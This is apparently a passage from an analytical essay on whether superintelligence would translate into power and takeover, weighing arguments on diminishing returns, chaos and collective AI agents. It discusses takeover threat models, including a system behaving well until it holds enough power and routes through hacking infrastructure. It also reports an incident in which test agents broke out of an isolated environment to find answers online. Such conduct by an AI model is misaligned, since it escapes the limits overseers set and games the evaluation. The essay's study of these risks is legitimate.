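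His other example is Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and was buried in an unmarked pauper's grave. Britain in the 18th and 19th centuries had a great many people like Trevithick, and it built a global empire. Patel's explanation is that intelligence has large spillovers, meaning benefits to people other than the thinker. He cites the economist Garett Jones for a similar contrast today between individuals and nations. This history is a good reason to doubt that a lone genius will rule the world, but also to expect a lot from a large number of clever agents in one place.

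### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view from the history of technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they propose discussing capability and power instead of intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They doubt that species can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and they think such a ranking would be irrelevant because AI will change the world only through the power it has or gives to others.

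On this account, humans are powerful because of their knowledge and tools. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate, which makes them "superintelligent" by ancestral standards. Yudkowsky would answer, as he does about guns and money, that the tools are products of human brains. They are, but those brains had existed for a very long time before anyone built a power station, and most of the growth in human power happened while the individual mind stayed about the same.

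An AI system can use tools too. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people will have the same tools, including AI, and that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They make an exception for chess, where the human partner in a team can hardly do better than defer to the program. They put this down to speed, and expect few important tasks to resemble chess. Even where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can automate the fast parts with narrow tools and leave people in charge of the whole. (On forecasting and persuasion they made predictions that researchers can test.)

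The comparison with people who use AI is reassuring only if those people keep making the decisions. A manager who has learned that the system's advice is nearly always better than her own will start to approve it without reading it. She and the system together can still achieve as much as before, but the system is then in effect making most of the decisions she is formally in charge of.

The essay describes a causal chain in which rising capability may give AI systems more power, and more power may lead to a loss of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities are likely to rise indefinitely. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a sufficiently capable system will find a way to gain power, so they concentrate on giving it safe goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from gaining enough power to threaten human control. They want developers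 to borrow methods from computer security and engineering, such as "least privilege", under which a program can access only what its current task requires, and circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set limit.

They also expect ordinary caution to do much to keep unreliable systems from gaining power. On this view, a system earns access by being reliable when little is at stake. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of something important.

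A system that wanted power could also earn access by behaving well until it had enough, as in Bostrom's scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor know this objection and treat deception as an engineering problem. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but point out that developers can detect it by inspecting a system's internals and using other AI systems. This is a reasonable hope, but a good record on small tasks is much better evidence that a system is competent than that it is honest, because a deceitful system would build the same record. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although an army is the kind of resource a takeover would need.

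### What changed in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to this framework as AI systems have improved, but they now qualify it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argued that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because many of the limits on an AI system's power come from laws, organisations and the physical world, and redesigning the system cannot remove them. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan wrote that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, and he now named self-improvement as one possible cause. He still thought that no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

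In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation to study these limits. They argue that the pace of social change depends more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on what AI can do. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. They regard this as the start of an inquiry, since the delay comes from rules and regulators could redesign the trials.

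Another post by Kapoor and Narayanan, from May 2026, is more relevant to takeover. Discussing misuse, they concede that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. They have human attackers in mind, but the same applies to an AI system that steals passwords, because slow adoption only holds back systems that need permission.

### Success as a collective achievement

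Grace also questions whether individual minds deserve the credit for human success. Her essay compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, a person of average intelligence in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of what Bob enjoys came from the intelligence of the many people who lived between them and shared what they learned. If human-level intelligence on its own puts an agent in Alice's position, slightly more of it may not help much.

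Grace also points out that trust matters. People hire, lend to and make deals with those they trust, so an agent with suspect goals may lose business to a less intelligent rival with a good reputation. This disadvantage could be large for a new kind of agent with no family, legal record or neighbours to vouch for it. But it depends on people being suspicious, and a system that seems honest and helpful to everyone who uses it would benefit from their trust.

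AI researcher François Chollet took the argument further in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). His own summary, which Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, describes the brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He argues that most human intelligence sits outside the brain, in civilization, and that the environment is now what holds people back. A better brain would therefore gain little unless everything around it improved too. His evidence includes children who grew up in the wild, outside human culture, and never developed human intelligence.

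Chollet also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, the mathematical result that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He infers that there is no general intelligence, only intelligence suited to particular situations.

Yudkowsky replies in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that nobody needs to solve all possible problems, because the world isn't random. He illustrates this with a rule that the mathematician Laplace used for predicting a coin of unknown bias. After M heads and N tails,

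probability that the next toss is heads = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any tosses, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2. After four heads and no tails it gives 5/6, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 151/227, or about two thirds. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 73% is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias and bad for most others, whereas the estimate from Laplace's rule soon approaches the bias of any coin. A person can predict a wider range of sequences still. If the tosses keep repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads every time, while a person spots the pattern and predicts each toss. None of them beats chance if every sequence is equally likely, but then even a thousand heads in a row would be no evidence about the next toss.

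Yudkowsky's reply works. One agent can be more general than another across the situations this world contains, which is why humans, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon. He is also right that there was no selection pressure for children who could develop without other people, since children nearly always had people around them. Their need for culture is therefore weak evidence about what engineers could build. He cites AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself. But Go is an easy case because a computer can simulate the whole game, and nobody can test a ministry's policies a million times overnight to see which ones work.

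A simpler answer to both Grace and Chollet is that AI systems learn from human writing. A new system therefore begins with much of the knowledge that separates Bob from Alice, but not with Bob's bank account, citizenship or friends. This makes the argument much weaker where it concerns knowledge, but leaves it almost as strong where it concerns position.

### Clean water

In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2025), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama supposes for the sake of argument that machines will become more intelligent than people in some respects. He still doubts that economic growth will explode, because he thinks intelligence is not the binding constraint. A binding constraint is the input that has to increase before more of the others can help.

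An engineer at a leading AI company suggested that AI would soon provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. Fukuyama answers that people already know what a good municipal water system looks like. The cities lack one because people with power over the project profit from its absence, don't want it or don't want to pay for it. A superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles, he writes, but "it will have no way of overcoming them."

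The table takes his obstacles one at a time. The second and third columns are illustrations of how far a good plan might go.

| Obstacle | What a very clever plan might do | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Residents don't want to pay more | Cut the cost | Someone with authority to set the charges |
| Water workers fear losing their jobs | Design a fair deal on pay and retraining | Money, and a union that trusts the offer |
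| Businesses object to torn-up streets | Shorten the works and schedule them well | Permits |
| The finance minister has other priorities | Show that the system saves money later | The minister's consent |
| Armed gangs resell water at extortionate prices | Predict what they will do | Police, or a payment that satisfies them |

Intelligence could help with every obstacle in the table, so Fukuyama goes too far when he says that a machine would have no way past them. Cities that now have clean water also faced opponents, and capable politicians and engineers bargained with them or outlasted them. But getting past each obstacle also requires something that belongs to somebody else. A cleverer plan makes consent easier to win but doesn't remove the need for it. An adviser with no office, budget or police would probably find that the first few improvements to the plan helped a lot and the next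 hundred hardly at all.

Fukuyama separately argues that designers improve physical products by building them, watching them fail and trying again. MIRI answered that kind of objection by saying that a fast thinker would need fewer trials. But a finance minister's decisions are harder to speed up than the development of a prototype.

### One clever person or a population?

The physicist, Trevithick, Alice and the adviser on the water project are all individuals, and the superintelligence that replaces them in these arguments is usually an individual too. But developers can copy an AI system. Chollet complained that believers in an intelligence explosion think only of individual agents. Yudkowsky answered that it hardly matters whether one imagines a hundred agents or one, so long as they pursue a goal coherently.

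A reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum applies this to his essay. Human societies have to combine people's different talents, and power goes to whoever directs them. Physicists know what is physically possible, but the authority belongs to a president who has little idea what physics could do with it. An AI system might combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue the same goals. Patel's essay gives no reason to think that such a group would stay poor, and his example of Britain suggests that it wouldn't.

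Trevithick died poor while spillovers from inventions like his made Britain rich. Among AI copies that share a goal, most of those spillovers would stay inside the group. Suppose, using made-up figures, that an inventor creates £100,000 of value, of which £1,000 goes to the inventor, £50,000 to other inventors who build on the work, and the rest to the public. A human inventor keeps 1% and may well die poor. If the inventors were instead a thousand AI copies with a single goal, whatever one passed to another would still serve that goal, so the group would keep 51%.

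That calculation assumes that the copies cooperate, and getting them to do so still takes work. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of a few dozen AI agents had written an entire operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92 in fees. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues found that the prompt was thousands of lines long. Google's engineers had also given the agents specialised roles, built a system to stop and restart any that got stuck, and added an agent to prevent cheating after an earlier team appeared to cheat. Even so, a human team of that size would cost more than $916.92 for a single morning's work.

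Agents can also cooperate when nobody wants them to. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Mounk describes a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which many agents coordinated in real time. They were supposed to solve test problems in an isolated environment. Their only goal was to do well on the test, but they broke out as a group to search the internet for the answers, obtaining access that nobody had granted them. Mounk's guest, Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, puts the risk of human extinction from AI in the same class as an alien landing.

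Greater numbers don't necessarily bring power, however. A thousand unemployed physicists have little more authority than one. Copying a system multiplies its labour and may give it a loyal organisation, but that organisation still has to get money, property and permission from the people who control them. It could take them by force or fraud, which is what worries Bostrom, or people could hand them over.

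### How authority changes hands

Presidents and chief executives delegate every day, usually to people who know more about the subject than they do. Under Patel's account of authority, they could also delegate to machines, and in some areas they already have.

Driverless taxis are the clearest case of power that depends on a government's permission. Regulators in the United States have allowed companies to run software-driven cars on public roads, but they revoked Cruise's licence after it had a worse safety record than its rival Waymo. Narayanan and Kapoor think this was a large part of why Cruise fell behind and closed, and they take it as evidence that markets and regulators punish careless use of AI.

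Narayanan and Kapoor's other example, social media, turned out differently. Social media companies let recommendation algorithms, a kind of AI, decide what enormous numbers of people see, and competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely on them more heavily. Critics blame the algorithms for many social ills, but researchers still dispute how much harm they do, and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to how easily people can trace harm to its cause. A car crash happens at a known time and place and involves a known manufacturer, so its cause is easier to trace than that of a gradual change in what a country reads.

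Most delegation by firms is more limited. Google's agents had a budget and could divide up the work among themselves. OpenAI's engineers have worked with the tractor maker John Deere and with farmers on systems that recommend how to apply pesticides, but the farmer still makes the decision, at least formally. The effect on profits has been uneven so far. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reported in Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*, only 37% of 1,719 respondents across 97 countries said that AI contributed to their operating profits. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations adapt slowly. The 37% figure doesn't measure how much authority the systems had, and a firm can hand over decisions long before it profits from them.

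None of these cases gives an AI system the formal power to set a tax or command troops. But Narayanan seems to expect that even the heads of large companies will delegate decisions to AI. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets him as predicting that AI will take over most decisions from someone like Tim Cook, Apple's long-time chief executive, and asks what role would then be left for human brains.

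Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will specify tasks and supervise the systems that carry them out. They admit that firms will always be tempted to remove the supervisor, since checking is slow and expensive, but they expect the resulting accidents to discourage it. Their own comparison suggests that accidents would discourage a firm from removing the supervisor of a fleet of taxis. Accidents would do much less to discourage this where the harm is slow or has many causes, and both would be true of a gradual loss of human control over an economy.

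### Outthinking the world and coming to run it

Showing that a lone AI system cannot outthink the world does not show that AI systems as a group cannot come to hold power. People who deny that intelligence brings power often argue for the first claim and then take comfort from the second.

The argument that power comes from authority, trust and resources is strong when applied to a single AI system acting alone. Without money or standing, the system would need the consent of many people who have no reason to give it, and intelligence is a poor substitute for military force. The argument isn't conclusive, because a system that is good enough at hacking could steal the resources it needs. But anyone who expects a single machine to go from a laboratory to world domination has to explain how it would overcome the people who already hold power and would defend it.

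The same arguments are much less reassuring about the group. Authority depends on acceptance, and people can come to accept AI systems. The residents and ministers in Fukuyama's city can obstruct a plan they dislike, but they might well ask for one that an AI system drew up and offer to pay for it. Slow adoption delays the result but does not prevent it. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor on the forum LessWrong, concedes much of what they say about the pace of change but still argues that AI may transform human life more than any earlier technology.

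Patel himself doesn't find this reassuring. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else "in normal capitalist ways", with no single AI outthinking the rest. They could do this without outwitting anyone. A firm that lets AI systems manage its purchasing and pricing might undercut one that doesn't. Customers would then choose the cheaper product, and the other firm would have to automate or close. If this kept happening, AI systems would make most of the decisions in most firms. Shareholders and legislators would keep their formal authority but rely on the same systems for advice about how to use it.

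Whether that would amount to takeover depends on the systems' goals and on whether people could still reverse course. If each firm's systems serve its owners, the power goes to the owners, which might be bad for everyone else but is a different problem. If the systems have goals of their own, they would already hold the position that the lone machine could not reach. People might then want their authority back. A regulator could withdraw Cruise's licence because its passengers had other ways to travel, but a government that tried to withdraw AI systems from most of its country's firms would need someone else who could run those firms.

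## The case that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns

Even an agent with money, allies and authority may gain less and less from becoming more intelligent. On this view, intelligence is very useful up to a point, after which factors outside the agent's control limit what it can achieve. Some experiments take a year no matter who runs them, and nobody can predict the weather three months ahead. A superintelligence would then be far better than people at some tasks and barely better at others, and the danger of takeover would depend on which tasks fell into each group.

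### Short-term work and long-term strategy

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that AI would have little advantage in long-term strategy. They call work short-term if people can judge the product as soon as it is finished. A bridge design is short-term even though the bridge should stand for a century, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Work is long-term if nobody can assess it with confidence until it has played out, as with a company's plan for the next decade or an attempt to take over the world.

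Barak and Edelman accept, for the sake of argument, that someone will build an AI system with long-term goals that far outperforms today's humans in many fields. But they argue that its rivals would be future people, who would have powerful short-term AI of their own. They imagine a competition between a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and a firm run and staffed entirely by AI. The second firm wins easily only if AI is much better than people at the chief executive's job.

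They doubt that it would be. Forecasts of a complicated situation get worse the further ahead they look. A sophisticated forecaster beats a simple rule of thumb by a wide margin at first, but the margin shrinks, and past some horizon the two do equally well. Long-term strategy depends on such forecasts, and also on the choices of a great many people who are themselves hard to predict. Past the horizon, then, a brilliant planner has no advantage over a competent one. (Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish test scores, on which chief executives and politicians average below doctors.)

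An AI's plans may also be hard to trust. If an AI adviser suggests selling a product at a loss to gain market share, a human executive can weigh that reason and watch the figures. But the plan might instead resemble a chess program's queen sacrifice, which may be right only because there is a good answer to every possible reply, and to every reply after that. A company board that adopted such a plan would have to follow it blindly for years. That would take a lot of trust, and boards often can't agree on whether even their human executives are any good.

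The argument is weakest where it separates short-term from long-term work. A commenter on the essay objects that science has long programmes too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman used it to complete the proof. Many companies plan no further ahead than the next quarter. A decade-long plan is usually a series of shorter pieces, and a planner who is better at each piece can revise the rest as results come in.

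Barak and Edelman also dismiss persuasion too quickly. They say that anyone who has tried to get a bone from a dog knows how little an intelligence advantage helps. But a person is much better at getting the bone than another dog is, because a person can think of offering chicken in exchange.

### Chaos and the forecasting horizon

Forecasts have a horizon because many systems are chaotic, which means that small differences in how they start grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's error doubles every two days. If the error is e at the start, then

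error after t days = e × 2^(t/2)

and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E that matters, which happens after

t = 2 × log₂(E / e) days

If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, a forecast that starts with an error 1/32 of the size that matters lasts ten days. That is roughly how long a detailed forecast stays better than a guess from past weather at the same place and time of year. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately allows about ten more doublings, which adds about 20 days. Measuring it a million times more accurately adds about 40. Adding a year would require shrinking the starting error by a factor of about 10^55. Quantum physics rules that out, because it leaves some uncertainty at the scale of atoms that no instrument can remove. Greater intelligence can't overcome this limit, because the missing information isn't in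 the data.

Chaotic systems can still have predictable averages. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Mumbai on a particular day two years from now, but anyone who knows the city can say that July will be wetter than January. A superintelligence might find regularities of this kind that people have missed. But some chaotic systems can settle into any of several patterns, or switch between them without warning, and then even the averages are unpredictable.

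It is less clear how far this applies to human affairs. Barak and Edelman say only that many realistic systems resemble chaotic ones without meeting the formal definition. Some trends, such as economic growth, have continued for generations, and planners can use them. The value of better information also depends on how quickly errors double. If errors about politics doubled every two months instead of every two days, a thousandfold improvement in information would add about 20 months to the forecast. A government that could forecast 20 months further ahead than its rivals would have an enormous advantage. Nobody knows the true doubling time, or whether there is a single one, so the mathematics shows that forecasts have a horizon but not that people are already close to it.

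Chaos may also make individual people somewhat harder to manipulate. If small disturbances in the brain affect what someone thinks next week, no manipulator could control that person's thoughts precisely for years. But fraud doesn't require such control, because a fraudster can send the same letter to ten thousand people and needs only a few to answer.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a broader account of the limits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Like Hanson, he asks how much extra intelligence adds when the other inputs stay the same. It may add little when another input is scarce, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring pilots. Amodei therefore tries to list the inputs that intelligence depends on.

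A standard economic model shows why they matter. Let I be the amount of intelligence and P the physical capacity to act, such as laboratories and machines, with both starting at 1. If each input needs the other, output might follow

output = 2 / (1/P + 1/I)

Output starts at 1. Ten times as much intelligence raises it to about 1.8, and a thousand times as much raises it to just under 2, which it can never exceed while P stays the same. Doubling P would then double output. If intelligence can replace physical capacity, a different formula applies:

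output = ((√P + √I) / 2)²

In that case a thousandfold increase in intelligence raises output to about 266. The disagreement about diminishing returns is largely about which formula is more accurate, which can differ from task to task.

Amodei lists five factors that limit what intelligence can do, one of which is the speed of the outside world. Even a very fast thinker has to wait for experiments, and the waits add up when each experiment depends on the one before. If a century of progress in some field includes a chain of 30 such experiments, and each takes at least two months, the chain takes at least five years however many geniuses work on it. Chains that don't depend on each other can run at the same time. This is why Amodei can be open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one.

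The need for data also limits what intelligence can achieve. Amodei notes that particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Yudkowsky once wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, as one hypothesis among others, by the third frame. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI calls this an overstatement of what intelligence can do alone, while another replies that Newton's theory is odd enough to make a clever observer look for alternatives. They are talking about different achievements, since thinking of a theory may take very little data but finding out that it is true takes more. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous AI researcher, also criticises the idea that a superintelligence could make impossible inferences from almost no input.

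The value of intelligence in choosing experiments is easier to measure. Imagine 1,000 equally likely theories, one of which is true, and experiments that each give a yes or a no. A researcher who tests the theories one by one needs about 500 experiments on average. A researcher who can always design an experiment that rules out half the remaining theories needs only ten, because ten yes-or-no results can distinguish 2¹⁰, or 1,024, theories. At one experiment a month, that is ten months instead of about 42 years. Even a more intelligent researcher could not guarantee finding the true theory in nine experiments, because nine results can distinguish only 512 theories.

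François Chollet, who earlier argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings, believes that intelligence in general has a similar ceiling. In posts quoted in Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, he compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder, since at some point the ball is almost a perfect sphere. The comparison fits the researcher whose experiments already halve the possibilities every time. But that researcher could still gain by running more experiments or thinking faster between them, and AI systems could have both advantages.

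Amodei calls the problem of chaos "intrinsic complexity". Even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than today's computers in the general three-body problem, which is to predict how three objects move under one another's gravity. He suspects that an economy is similar, so that no central planner could run it well. He also reports the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's counterargument that companies such as Walmart and Uber may be starting to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could.

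Human constraints include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei says that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators, although all of them work. He adds that these constraints would slow down an AI system with good values, because it would not want to break laws or harm people. But a system without such values, such as one attempting a takeover, might ignore the law and would face only the resistance that people could put up.

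The last factor is physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. These limits are absolute, but winning a war on Earth doesn't require exceeding the speed of light, and today's computers use far more than the minimum energy.

Amodei thinks that the other factors limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but that it can get around many of them later, for instance by inventing a laboratory test that replaces experiments on live animals. In biology, he expects AI to make major discoveries at least ten times as frequent, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years. One reason is that the same few researchers often make several such discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Another is that many discoveries could have come earlier. For example, biologists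 had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, for about 25 years before anyone realized it could edit genes.

This is an argument for large but limited returns. CRISPR is good evidence that the returns are large, since the missing piece was an idea rather than a machine. The tenfold figure is a guess, as Amodei says.

### Does Amodei believe in superintelligence?

Amodei is much more alarmed in his more recent writing. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he imagines a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman. He writes that AI systems of that kind would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over the world if they chose to. The best counterargument he can think of is that they would have no bodies, and he answers that they could use existing robots or work through people who had never met them.

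Three months later, *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a post on LessWrong, started a dispute about what Amodei thinks. The post defines belief in superintelligence as thinking that intelligence beyond the human level would bring large further gains in the ability to steer the world, and that building it is practical. As evidence, it cites the achievements in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which it considers too modest for someone who believes this, and several Anthropic employees' descriptions of Amodei as less convinced than they were. The post's author expects far stranger things, such as advanced nanotechnology arriving much faster than human researchers could manage.

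Several commenters objected to the title. They argued that a data centre full of tireless geniuses is already a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, so Amodei believes in superintelligence but expects it to achieve less. They have the stronger argument about the word. The remaining disagreement is about returns to intelligence above the level of genius. One commenter quoted an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat in which Amodei doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses at some problems in biology, because someone still has to try things out and get medicines past regulators. He thought that intelligence has a very high ceiling in chess and Go but faces many limits in the real world.

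Other commenters found this overconfident. Human minds differ greatly even though every brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that minds without that limit could be much more intelligent. This is good evidence that greater intelligence is possible, but it doesn't show how useful that intelligence would be. One commenter observed that our best laws of physics fit on a postcard, so we should need fewer experiments than people think. Another answered that you can't learn what a dog is from those laws. A mind that knew every law would still have to learn how living things on Earth happen to be built, though perhaps from many fewer observations than we would need.

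In the same interview, Amodei said that an AI that did not have to care about people could perhaps go to Mars and build its own society out of automated factories. So some of the limits he describes apply only to AI that tries to improve human society at a pace people can accept. His doubts about a Machine God also offer little reassurance, since he thinks a country of geniuses could probably take over.

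He has clearly changed his view of how fast AI will improve. In 2024 he expected AI to help build better AI, but thought diminishing returns would make the effect smaller than people imagined. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, he writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build better AI. He worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one in the Hugging Face incident could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

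This fits his framework fairly well. Several of his five limits hardly apply to AI research, which takes place mostly on computers and doesn't require growing cells or recruiting patients. His views on other fields seem to have changed less. In his September essay, he still expects AI to take five to ten years to cure most major diseases.

### Controlling what nobody can predict

A planner who can act on a system repeatedly doesn't need to forecast it far ahead. Another commenter on Understanding AI supports this point by quoting the pseudonymous writer Gwern on the tokamak, a machine that uses magnets to hold extremely hot gas, or plasma, in place. The plasma is so unstable that it would escape within milliseconds if left alone. Control systems can still hold it because they react quickly, even though they aren't especially clever.

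Suppose an object drifts from its target, and its distance from the target doubles every second. An operator can measure that distance to within a millimetre. Without correction, an error of one millimetre grows to about a kilometre in 20 seconds, so the operator cannot forecast the object's position a minute ahead. But if the operator moves the object back to within a millimetre of the target every second, it never strays more than two millimetres. The operator can keep this up for years while predicting only one second ahead.

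Speed can also make up for poor measurement. If the operator corrects the object's position every ten seconds, keeping it within a metre requires placing it to within about a millimetre, because the error doubles every second and so grows 1,024-fold between corrections. With a correction every second, placing it to within half a metre is enough. Gwern says that the speed of control, the quality of prediction and the strength of intervention can substitute for one another. An AI system that thinks much faster than people would be well placed to rely on speed. It might not know who will win next year's election, but it could test a new message every hour and keep whatever worked.

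Feedback is a strong reply to the claim that chaos makes superior intelligence useless over long periods. But the operator needs a means of acting on the system and has to stay in contact with it. A tokamak has powerful magnets around it, whereas an AI system without money or access to anything has no equivalent. People can also resist deliberately, which plasma can't. A government that notices someone steering events can steer the other way, and people can make some of their actions impossible to predict. If guards choose their patrol route by tossing a coin, a superintelligence can't predict it any better than anyone else can. Feedback is therefore most helpful to an agent that already has a good position, or whose opponents haven't noticed it.

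### Small edges and short plans

A slight advantage can decide a long contest. Suppose an agent with plenty of money makes a series of £1 bets, each with a 51% chance of winning. It has about a 54% chance of being ahead after 100 bets and about a 98% chance after 10,000. A system only marginally better than people at business or politics could therefore beat them overall if it competed often enough.

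The agent would also have to survive early losses. If it starts with £10 against an opponent with unlimited funds, the same agent eventually goes broke about 67% of the time. If it starts with £100, it goes broke about 2% of the time. A small edge in skill helps an agent with reserves far more, which is another way the benefit of intelligence depends on position.

Long-term planners are also proving easier to build than Barak and Edelman expected. They concluded that training over long horizons would face a fundamental obstacle. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding success, and the system learns little from a reward that comes only at the end of a long task if most attempts fail before then. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, about 37% of attempts survive 100 steps, but only about 0.004% survive 1,000. Yet developers have found ways to train systems for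 longer tasks, and Amodei wrote in January 2026 that systems stay coherent for longer as they become more capable.

An agent that is no better than people at ten-year plans can still make shorter ones. Another reader of Barak and Edelman's essay points out that an AI would have to find only one clever strategy that people could not match, perhaps not even a deep one. Barak and Edelman expect AI to have its greatest advantage in short-term work, which by their definition includes hacking, because a break-in either succeeds or fails. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, names hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons as advantages that AI systems could have in a takeover. None of these requires knowing what the world will look like in ten years.

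Barak and Edelman would answer that defenders can have the same advantages. For example, people could use short-term AI to write software that is mathematically proven to be secure. That is possible, but human safety would then depend on a race between two sets of AI systems rather than on any limit to what intelligence can do. Barak now seems much less confident about the race. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak hopes that trustworthy AI systems can keep ahead of untrustworthy ones, but thinks that people will quickly lose control on the current path.

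### Which aims the limits block

The limits are real, but each one blocks a narrower set of aims than "anything very ambitious".

| Limit | Aims it blocks | Aims it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the physical world | Finishing sooner than the longest chain of necessary experiments or building work | Running many projects at once |
| Need for data | Settling a question that no existing evidence bears on | Learning more from each new measurement |
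| Chaos | Plans that depend on one exact event far in the future | Frequent correction, or preparing for many outcomes |
| Human constraints | Aims that need consent, if people refuse and the agent respects the refusal | Aims that the agent can reach by deceit, theft or force |
| Physical law | Faster-than-light travel and unlimited computing | Almost everything that people and states compete for |

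Curing ageing runs into the first four limits, because it requires long experiments, new data, some understanding of a very complicated body, and patients who agree to take part. A takeover might run into fewer. It doesn't require a particular outcome on a particular date, so the agent can wait for an opportunity, and an agent willing to take over has no reason to respect people's refusal.

The slowness of physical processes would probably be the most serious obstacle. A system that had to build its own robot army would have to wait for mines and factories, which would give people time to notice. It would also need data on how armies and governments respond to an attack, and a failed test could expose it. These limits make a sudden takeover through new machinery much less likely. They offer far less protection against a system that breaks into the computers already running power grids, banks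 and weapons, because people have already built that infrastructure.

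## The objection that the bigger they are, the harder they fall

An agent can fail by attempting too much, even when no physical limit prevents it from succeeding. A strong climber who walks up gentle hills will nearly always reach the top. But strong climbers tend to attempt the Himalayas, where they turn back more often than hill walkers do and are far more likely to die. People make a similar point about the powerful when they say that the bigger they are, the harder they fall.

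Applied to AI, the proverb is an objection to inferring success from intelligence. More capable agents take on larger aims, which fail more often and with worse consequences, so greater capability need not make an agent more likely to succeed. A superintelligence attempting takeover might have no better odds than a clerk trying to change a vaccination rule.

Capable agents can plausibly take on larger aims. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes more capable AI agents as able to pursue more complex goals. They can break a goal into steps that must happen in a certain order, change the plan as circumstances change, and achieve one thing while preventing another. But a system that can pursue complex goals might spend all its time on simple tasks, such as sorting mail. The objection also assumes that something pushes capable agents towards the limit of what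 they can do. In people this is often pride or competition, while in today's AI systems it is largely the users, who assign harder work once a system has proved reliable at easier work.

### Always a harder problem

In *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* (2025), the pseudonymous blogger juggins argues that no level of intelligence eliminates failure, because there is always a harder problem to attempt. The argument depends on the difference between knowing facts and knowing how to do something. Agents mostly learn how to do things by trying and failing. Reading about other people's attempts reduces the number of failures, but a superintelligence that tried something radically new would have no earlier attempts to learn from, so it would make mistakes of its own.

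This seems right about tasks at the limit of an agent's ability, but a takeover might not be one of them. One commenter observed that Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was wrong, and asked whether such mistakes help chimpanzees much in a conflict with humans. They don't, because controlling chimpanzees is far easier for us than proving the theorem. Similarly, a superintelligence could constantly fail at its hardest projects and still outmanoeuvre people very reliably.

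juggins agrees, and expects that defeating humanity would be a stretch for such a system only briefly. The essay treats mistakes as an extra danger, since a system that could outwit us might also kill us by accident while attempting some very advanced physics.

Another commenter expected mistakes to almost disappear above a certain level of intelligence, because the system could rehearse its plans in simulations. A simulation built from millions of identical particles needs few measurements to set up, since the same rules govern every particle. Such simulations would help a great deal with designing a machine, but less with a plan that depends on chaotic events. The commenter also conceded that a system could not simulate a more intelligent rival without in effect building it.

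### Long-Term Capital Management

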